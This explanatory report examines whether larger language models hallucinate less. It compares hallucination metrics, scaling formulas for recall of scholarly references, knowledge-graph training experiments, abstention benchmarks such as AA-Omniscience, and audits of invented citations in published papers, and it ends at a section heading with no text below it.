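# Does Scaling Language Models Reduce Hallucination? The Evidence and the Competing Explanations

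## What is a hallucination, and how is it counted?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When someone asks a chatbot for a date or a court ruling, it sometimes gives a well-written but false answer in the same tone as a true one. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Developers have spent years making the models larger, and larger models do better on most tests. Whether they also hallucinate less depends a good deal on what "larger" means and on how researchers count hallucinations.

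### Where a model's facts sit

Developers build a model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. The model goes through an enormous body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that really followed more probable. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and big models have hundreds of billions of them. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language.

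Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in a likely way but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. It also shapes when the model answers and when it declines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes reducing hallucination as a frequent goal of post-training.

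A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. They hold what the model learned, from grammar to geography, with no separate file of facts and their sources. Answering from the parameters alone is called closed-book recall. A user can also supply information by pasting an article into the prompt, and software can do so by retrieval, which means fetching documents or search results and adding them to the model's input. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of these techniques, notes that knowledge in the parameters can become outdated. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes the difficulty of correcting that knowledge without retraining the model.

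### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These dates are hallucinations because they are wrong but look like correct answers. A misspelt word is also an error, but it would not usually be called a hallucination.

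Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a stricter definition that would count only confident errors as hallucinations. If a model writes "I am not sure, but maybe 3 July", they classify the reply as expressed uncertainty, because the wording gives the reader a cue to check the date.

Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model has no sensory experience. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising that they are false or meaning to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. They argue that a patient fills a gap in memory with a plausible story, and that a model's output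 can look much the same where its training left a gap, though the mechanisms differ. "Confabulation" is less familiar, as Smith and colleagues concede, and it also borrows from human psychology.

A more practical problem with "confabulation" is that it has since acquired narrower, conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that survive every rewording and setting they try. They would not count the sotorasib error as a confabulation, because the right answer sometimes appears. "Hallucination" is the safer general term because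 of this conflict, although it is vague.

Hallucinations also differ in what they contradict. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the text the model was given. In its example, an article says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Its example of an "extrinsic" hallucination is the claim that hunters wiped out the Parisian Tiger in 1885. The animal never existed, and the model was given no text to misread. Anyone can check the summary against the article, but support for a claim from memory could be anywhere in the training data, or might not be there at all. The dispute over scale is mostly about false answers from memory, because more parameters and more training text directly affect what a model can recall.

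*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges answers from memory against the model's training data, not against the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination by this definition. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model, asked where the document places them, answers "Paris", the answer is true of the world but still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The definition is clear in principle but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. A test that grades against a reference answer will also mark an outdated answer wrong, like any other incorrect answer.

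### Four things called scaling

"Scaling" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the computation that goes into training, or the computation a model uses when it answers. The first three hang together. A common approximation for the standard design is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

where compute is a count of arithmetic operations. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text needs about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ of them. So does a model with 5 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. "Trained with more compute" therefore does not tell anyone whether the model is bigger, or merely went through more text.

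Even the parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. They use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, so each model has a total size and a smaller active size.

A model can also use more computation at answer time, by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by making several attempts and comparing them. This does not change the parameters, so it adds no new facts to them, although the model may make better use of those already there.

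Real comparisons seldom isolate one of these quantities. A company's larger model was often also trained on more text and post-trained differently, in which case a difference in hallucination cannot be attributed to parameter count alone.

### Counting short answers

The simplest kind of test uses many questions with short, definite answers and sorts the replies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that gives no figure and admits uncertainty counts as an abstention, the general term for declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Under these rules, "maybe 28.0, but I am not sure" would presumably be wrong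 because it gives a figure, though Kim and colleagues would not call it a hallucination.

Write $c$ for the number of correct replies, $p$ for partly correct, $i$ for incorrect and $a$ for abstentions. Then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{error share} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

Accuracy and error share are both fractions of all the questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, keeps this definition.

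Published test results disagree partly because other groups calculate different fractions under nearly the same name. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for what this report calls the error share. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, leaving out abstentions.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A small model and a large one answer the same 100 questions, and we ignore partly correct replies.

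| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong | 40 | 24 |
| Declined | 40 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 70% |
| Error share | 40% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% (40 of 80) | 80% (24 of 30) |
| Wrong among attempted answers | 67% (40 of 60) | 26% (24 of 94) |

Wrong answers fall from 40 to 24, yet the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 80%. "Larger models hallucinate less" is true here of the error share, and "larger models hallucinate more" is true of the hallucination rate. There is no contradiction, because the measures fit together:

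$$\text{error share} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}.$$

For the small model that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for the large one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The large model guesses more often when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer much less often. Even if it never declined, it would give 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than the small model's 40.

The most useful figure depends on the reader's purpose. The error share matters most to someone about to ask the model a question, because it gives the chance of getting a false answer. For someone who already has an answer, the share of attempted answers that are wrong is more useful. The hallucination rate shows how often a model answers when it should hold back, and it can be very high even for a model that is rarely wrong.

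None of the error measures is enough on its own, because a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, zero, on error share and hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The small model scores −20, the large model +46, and the model that always declines 0.

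Tests also disagree on whether abstention is good. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if confident, and their index does not penalise abstention. Bang and colleagues count abstention as a "false refusal" in a test whose answers all come from Wikipedia, reasoning that the model has probably seen the fact. In another of their tests, which asks about animals and products that do not exist, declining to answer is the right response.

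### Rare facts and confidence

In the example, the small model's hallucination rate covers 80 questions and the large model's covers only 30. If the large model knows everything the small one knows, both models missed those 30, which probably involve more obscure facts than the 50 that only the large model answered. Comparing both models on the same 30 questions would be a fairer test of willingness to guess.

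Researchers use "the long tail" to mean the many obscure facts that each appear rarely in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the capitals of countries, which recur constantly, with one-off details such as birthdays. A test's difficulty depends heavily on how much of the tail it samples. Bang and colleagues try to control for this by grouping Wikipedia pages into ten levels by an importance score, a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training text. Jackson and colleagues select questions that are hard for leading models, so 40% accuracy on their test does not mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong.

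To decline the right questions, a model needs some usable signal of how likely it is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A well-calibrated model can still know little. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains one day in five, is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee abstention either, because a model may accurately assign its best guess a 30% probability and then give the guess without mentioning the uncertainty.

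### Counting errors in long answers

A biography or an explanation can be mostly right but contain a few errors, so evaluators usually split the text into separate claims and check each one instead of giving the whole answer a single mark. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which yields one claim each about its chrysanthemum design, white background and square shape. One model extracts the claims, a search step finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a model then checks whether the passages support each claim. The result is the share of checked claims that are supported.

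This measure favours short answers. Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another contains 40, 28 of them supported. The short answer scores 90% and the long one 70%, though the long one contains three times as many supported claims (and 12 unsupported claims instead of 1). Bang and colleagues therefore add a second score, the number of supported claims as a percentage of a target of 32. The short answer scores 28% on it and the long one 88%.

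A claim can also be unsupported without being false. If the Wikipedia passages omit a true detail, the claim still fails the check, so one minus the share of supported claims will overstate how much of the answer is wrong.

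## Do larger models get more facts right?

On average, models with more parameters recall more facts from memory, and this pattern holds across several model families and quite different tests. Fairly small models can recall facts that appear often in the training text, but recalling rare facts takes far more parameters. Training choices also matter, enough that a small model sometimes outperforms one several times its size.

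By 2023, researchers already knew that models' accuracy was linked to how rare a subject is. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) recounts two early findings. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mention a question's subject, and Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues then combined model size and subject frequency in one formula. They are a different team from Smith, Greaves and Panch, who proposed the word "confabulation".

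### Testing recall with scholarly references

The researchers asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and received 8,913 references in total. References work well for testing factual accuracy because software can look up a title, an author or a year. The topics ranged from broad to narrow. OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, lists about 8.5 million works on health, 13,463 on malaria prevention and 1,331 on insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. It lists 32 on the narrowest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas.

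The prompt required each model to give the list without commentary, which left little room to decline. The test therefore measures what a model can recall when pushed to answer, and provides little evidence of whether it would decline if allowed to. Each model also chose which papers to name. That is easier than supplying the details of a particular paper, because the model can pick the ones it remembers best.

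A checking service called SourceVerify compared each reference with the published record. A matching field counts in the reference's favour, a contradicted one counts against it, and a field the model left out is ignored. The title and the identifier (a permanent code such as a DOI) have a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier. The authenticity score is then

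$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 - 0.15}{0.75} = 0.60.$$

Kimi K2, a language model, then scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). Quality is authenticity times relevance, so our example scores 0.30 if it is partly relevant. An average quality of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the references exist.

The grading looks sound, with some reservations. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. It accepted no invented papers, and all 17 disagreements were over real papers that it had failed to confirm. The paper's first author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors did the human ratings behind these figures. Kimi K2, which judged relevance, was also one of the 38 models under test, although its judgements rarely differed from those of human raters.

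### The formula

Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, unlike the mixture-of-experts models. The 16 have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and come from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The result is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

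$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, the unit the published coefficients require. $S$ is the number of works OpenAlex lists on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Take climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and a model with 8 billion parameters. The logarithm of 8 is 0.90 and that of 1.2 million is 6.08, so the sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.06, and $\sigma(-1.06)$ is 0.26. The same steps give the other predictions:

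| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

On these numbers, the largest model does only slightly better on the rare topic than the smallest does on the common one. The two coefficients also imply that if a topic has a tenth as many works, a model needs about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality, because $10^{0.46/1.48} \approx 2$. From climate change to rural school dropout, the number of works falls tenfold more than four and a half times, so a model needs about 26 times as many parameters to do as well on the rarer topic.

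Under the formula, a model needs about 1.3 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on climate change and about 33 trillion on the 32-work topic. Smith and colleagues give roughly 50 trillion for the second figure, and rounding the coefficients does not explain the difference. The estimates for both topics extend the curve far beyond 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest model it is based on, so neither is very reliable.

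DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but each score comes from a single list of about ten references. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between its quality score and the number of works on a topic was close to zero. A low score on the narrowest topic does not necessarily mean that a model invented references. With so few works to choose from, it might list real papers that are only partly relevant, which earn half marks.

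Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality between model–topic pairs, and topic frequency adds 18%, for a total of 60% ($R^2 = 0.60$). The other 40% includes some large differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B also outscored Gemma 3 27B (0.22), which has more than three times as many parameters. Newer models don't always score higher, either. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61.

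The formula roughly predicts what happens when a developer makes a bigger model in much the same way as a smaller one. Within Llama, Gemma and Mistral, a tenfold increase in parameters raised average quality by between 0.22 and 0.24. The formula is much less useful for choosing between two companies' models. It also describes a correlation measured on one kind of fact in one language, and larger models may have had better training data as well as more parameters.

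More computation at answer time did not substitute for size. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but made the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions worse. This would be expected if the missing details were not in the parameters.

### From templates to real papers

The S-shaped curve has three regions, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. On the floor, models barely recall papers and instead fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

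Over the range of model sizes where references improve, their quality rises steadily with the logarithm of size. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B model and 72% from the 405B model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Many of the rest were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or a co-author, so larger models pass through an intermediate stage between inventing papers and citing them perfectly.

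Further gains are small among the highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 all had quality scores between 0.76 and 0.81, though this may not be a ceiling, since DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.85. Part of the shortfall comes from irrelevant references rather than poor memory. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest authenticity score of all 38 models, 0.92, but its quality score was lower because Kimi K2 judged some of its references to be off topic.

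### Signal and interference

Why should the logarithms of size and frequency simply add up? Smith and colleagues base their explanation on superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart. A network can represent a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If the concepts were few enough, each could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and the network could read out one without disturbance from the rest. A language model meets far more concepts than that, so their directions overlap, and reading out one concept also picks up traces of others:

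$$\text{readout}_i = \langle v_i, v_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from everything else. Two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. More parameters give the model more dimensions, which reduces interference, while more mentions of the concept in the training text strengthen the signal. The model recalls the concept when the signal is stronger than the interference, so recall depends on the ratio of the two, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference of their logarithms.

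The same account suggests why the long tail is expensive. Smith and colleagues estimate from OpenAlex that the frequency of the $k$-th most common concept is proportional to $k^{-1.23}$. If signal strength is simply proportional to frequency, the model recalls every concept down to a rank $k^*$ at which signal and interference are equal:

$$(k^*)^{-1.23} \propto N^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k^* \propto N^{0.41}.$$

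A hundred times as many dimensions then takes the model only about 6.5 times as far down the ranking.

The paper presents this account as "superposition-inspired" rather than as a derivation. It assumes that signal, dimensions and topic frequency all follow power laws, which its data cannot check separately. The S-shaped curve was chosen partly because it keeps quality between 0 and 1. Another mechanism in which size and repetition both help could produce much the same curve, so the formula can describe the data well even if the explanation is wrong.

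If recall depends on how often a paper appears in the training data, small models should recall mainly famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. Citation counts fit this prediction. Among correctly recalled papers, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten dense models, the median fell by slightly more than half for each tenfold increase in parameters. Citations are only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data, but highly cited papers are presumably in more reference lists.

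### Models trained on a known set of facts

When a released model gets a birth date wrong, outsiders can rarely tell why. The date might have been missing from the training text, wrong in the text, or correct there but not retained by the model. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on facts they controlled completely.

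The facts came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of statements called triples. Each triple has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as an album, the relation "track" and the name of a song. The models learned only from these triples. They had from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and the main experiments used 1% or 10% of the data, about 6.5 million or 65 million triples. Each triple appeared once in every pass over the data.

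Hron and colleagues tested each model by giving it a subject and a predicate and letting it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the object never appeared with that pair in the data. The models could not decline to answer, so their "hallucination rate" is an error share in the terms used above.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training both reduced errors. But at a temperature of 1.0, even the largest model, after the longest training on the smaller dataset, still made errors on about 5% of the facts it was trained on. At that setting, the model draws each token at random according to its learned probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable token, and the error rate fell to about 1.5%. Most of the errors at 1.0 therefore seem to have come from random draws when the most probable token was correct.

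Lowering the temperature makes a model produce fewer false statements, but also fewer of the true ones. For example, an album has several tracks, and a model that always gives its most likely answer keeps naming the same one. Long answers involve a similar trade-off, since a model can improve its score by claiming less.

No model of any size got its error share below 50% on facts outside the training data. A model can guess some missing facts from patterns in the facts it has seen, but nobody can infer the tracks on an unfamiliar album. More parameters help a model retain facts from its training data, but they can't supply a birth date that wasn't there.

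Repetition mattered as much as size. A model needed 20 or more passes over the data to approach its lowest possible error, whereas developers usually train on text for one pass or a few. With such long training, however, errors on unseen facts eventually began to rise. The most accurate models were also about ten times the size given by Hoffmann and colleagues' widely used 2022 rule for that amount of data. The rule is designed to get the best text prediction from a given amount of compute, and a model can predict text well without remembering every fact in it.

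The most surprising result is that errors became more common when the model was trained on 10% of the data instead of 1%, with the number of parameters and passes held constant. More training text normally makes a language model better, but here each new triple was one more thing to memorise and gave little help with the others. A model with a higher error rate can still know more in total. With invented numbers, a model that remembers 95% of 6.5 million facts knows about 6.2 million, while one that remembers half of 65 million knows 32.5 million, about five times as many, even though it is wrong far more often about what it has read.

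Comparisons of released models cannot separate the effects of parameters and training text, because the two usually grow together. Hron and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors when trained on the same facts, that seeing a fact once is often not enough for a model to learn it, and that adding facts without adding parameters can make recall worse. They also found that a model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appeared word for word in its training data and no false version did.

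The experiment's figures don't apply to chatbots, because its models were tiny by current standards and ordinary text is far more repetitive than a list of triples. A common fact appears many times in a single pass through web text, while a birthday mentioned only once is much more like a triple seen once. The experiment is therefore probably a better guide to rare facts than to common ones.

### Are a larger model's errors harder to spot?

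Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, which are models that judge whether another model's answer is a hallucination. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, because if a language model is wrong only 5% of the time, a detector that never flags an answer is right 95% of the time. The researchers instead combined precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged) into a single score over many flagging thresholds. The larger the language model, the lower its detector scored.

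They conclude that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect, and treat their score as independent of how often the language model is wrong. This is a mistake, because precision depends on how many of the answers are false. For example, if a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, 94% of the answers it flags are false when half of all answers are false. When only 5% of all answers are false, the same detector's precision falls to 46%.

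Some of the decline may therefore occur just because larger models make errors less often. The decline is still a practical problem for anyone relying on such a detector, since more of its alarms will be false. But it doesn't show that a given false answer from a large model is harder to detect than one from a small model.

### Right subject, wrong detail

The tests so far ask for a reference or a single fact. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions, so researchers can see which kinds of facts models get wrong. Its software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

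The software first compares the answer with a description of the subject. If the two differ too much, it counts the answer as describing something else, perhaps another person or an invented one. It then checks the three details in each answer that passes. On average, small models (8 to 32 billion parameters) got the subject wrong in 55% of the answers they attempted, and larger commercial models did so in 12%. The difference was smaller among answers that passed, where the software marked about 52% of the small models' details wrong and 27% of the larger models'.

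The commercial models' sizes are secret, so some individual results are more informative than these averages:

| Model | Parameters | Declined | Wrong subject (share of attempts) | Details marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 6% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 3% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 38% | 11% | 27% |
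| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1% | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | not disclosed | under 1% | 11% | 29% |

Within the Llama models, both kinds of error fall as size increases. Errors in details fall mostly between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and only a little further at 405 billion. As in Smith and colleagues' data, Llama gets many more facts right than a Qwen model of nearly the same size. In both tests, which use different questions and grading, accuracy depends on the model family as well as the parameter count.

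The wrong-subject figures are hard to compare because some models declined far more questions than others. Llama 3.1 405B declined 38% of the questions, presumably including many it would have got wrong, while Kimi K2 answered almost all of them. Llama's lower error figure therefore doesn't prove that it recognises more subjects than Kimi K2 does. GPT-4.1's results are clearer evidence of recognition, because it rarely described the wrong subject even though it declined almost no questions.

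Even the better models rarely got everything right. About 40% of their checked answers had exactly one detail marked wrong, and another 19% had two or three. Such answers may be worse for a reader than obviously confused ones, because a description that is right about the person and the career gives no reason to doubt the birthplace.

These figures overstate how often the models make false claims, because the software marks a detail wrong even if the model leaves it out, which isn't a hallucination. The checks are also imperfect. The subject check agreed with human judges 79% of the time, and the detail check agreed 88% of the time.

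How often texts mention a fact could explain the pattern. Robertson and colleagues point out that texts mention the artist behind an album more often than its record label. Every article on the album helps a model learn what the album is, but perhaps only a few name the label. If so, the long tail includes obscure details about well-known subjects as well as obscure subjects, and a model can answer many questions about an album correctly but still get its label wrong.

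### Have invented references disappeared?

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, November 2026) seems at first to make much of this evidence out of date. It repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations when given the same prompts, although some other models still did.

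Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For invented citations, that would mean a rate of about 11% or below, which could still be high. The best models are well under that threshold. In a commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate for current frontier models as at or approaching zero.

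This is a real improvement, and it is broadly consistent with the results of Smith and colleagues. Their weakest scores came from small models, and a test of the latest commercial models doesn't include a model with 1 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6's authenticity score of 0.92 suggests that their best models already did well in 2026. Their test was also harder, because they deducted marks for real papers that were off topic or cited with the wrong year and journal. When they scored only whether a model gave the exact title of a real paper, quality rose more steeply with model size.

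Citing real papers also requires less knowledge than it seems to. A model writing a literature review needs only a few works and can choose ones it remembers well, so it may stop inventing papers long before it can recall most of the papers in a field. Queen and Zou's other results are consistent with this, because hallucinations in niche domains had become less common but still occurred.

Their study orders models by release date, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from size. Size still seems to help within a generation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that larger versions of both GPT-5 and Claude hallucinated less in a test of long conversations. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a mid-sized model, so if it now rarely invents a citation, better training is probably part of the reason.

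Invented references have become more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 citations in papers from 2025 were hallucinated. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found about 4 invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

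The two audits give very different totals. Topaz's team found only 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, over more than three years. The team looked only at biomedical papers and counted a reference as invented only if its title was missing from four databases, while Yin also included preprints from other fields. The true number is quite uncertain, but both audits show a steep rise.

The number of invented references in published papers can rise even as models produce fewer, because many more researchers now use AI to write. Publication also takes time, typically 100 to 200 days after submission according to The Decoder, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. Topaz also cautions that not everyone uses the newest model, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s coverage of the Stanford study.

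Free models may be improving less. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates in legal work are probably not falling for free and low-cost models. People who represent themselves in court are among those likely to depend on these models, and they often lack access to the legal databases needed to check a citation.

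## Do larger models admit ignorance more often?

Larger models don't reliably admit ignorance more often. They can answer more questions, but when they lack an answer, some nearly always decline and others usually guess. Two models released by the same company a few months apart can differ more in this respect than models of very different sizes. Size helps most clearly with recognising that a request is mathematically or logically impossible, which is a different skill from recognising an obscure fact as unknown.

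### Early evidence that size made things worse

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling.

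Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at imitating text, including the false things people often write. On ordinary trivia questions in the same style, larger models did better. The test's design also put the largest models at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers tested many questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it consistently got right. They counted uninformative replies such as "no comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well without knowing the answers.

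This pattern did not hold in later models. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and much better after it. A high score is now weaker evidence of truthfulness, because the questions have been public for years and models have probably seen them in training. TruthfulQA also tests falsehoods that appear in many texts, so it is a poor test of how models handle rarely mentioned facts.

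Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues came closer to testing abstention in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks including sums, anagrams, and geography and science questions, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". Models that were larger and trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones. Wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant replies, and so made up a larger share of the replies that were not correct. That share is nearly the same as the hallucination rate defined earlier.

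This was a fair description of the models of the time, the newest of which was GPT-4. But "avoidant" included off-topic replies, which base models often give, so part of the decline came from models learning to stay on topic. In the GPT family, size and instruction training also increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study shows the trend that developers' methods produced up to 2023, and some developers have since built models that both know more and decline to answer more often.

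### What the Artificial Analysis test measures

The most useful current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test whose scores are defined in the first section. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the vague ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

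The test's prompt invites the model to admit ignorance. Most users never give such an instruction, and a model could behave quite differently without it.

A second model grades the replies, and some of its rules are debatable. If the answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library, it marks "1.5" as incorrect, although that is hardly a fabrication. The grading is more lenient in one example from the instructions, where a model says it doesn't know which philosopher first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply counts as not attempted, so a model can avoid a penalty by admitting ignorance before it guesses. That seems reasonable, since the reader has been warned.

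At launch, the three scores ranked the models very differently. The error shares here, and the last two index scores, follow from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues published:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
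| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 guessed far more often when it lacked the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones.

### Accuracy rises with size, but the hallucination rate does not reliably fall

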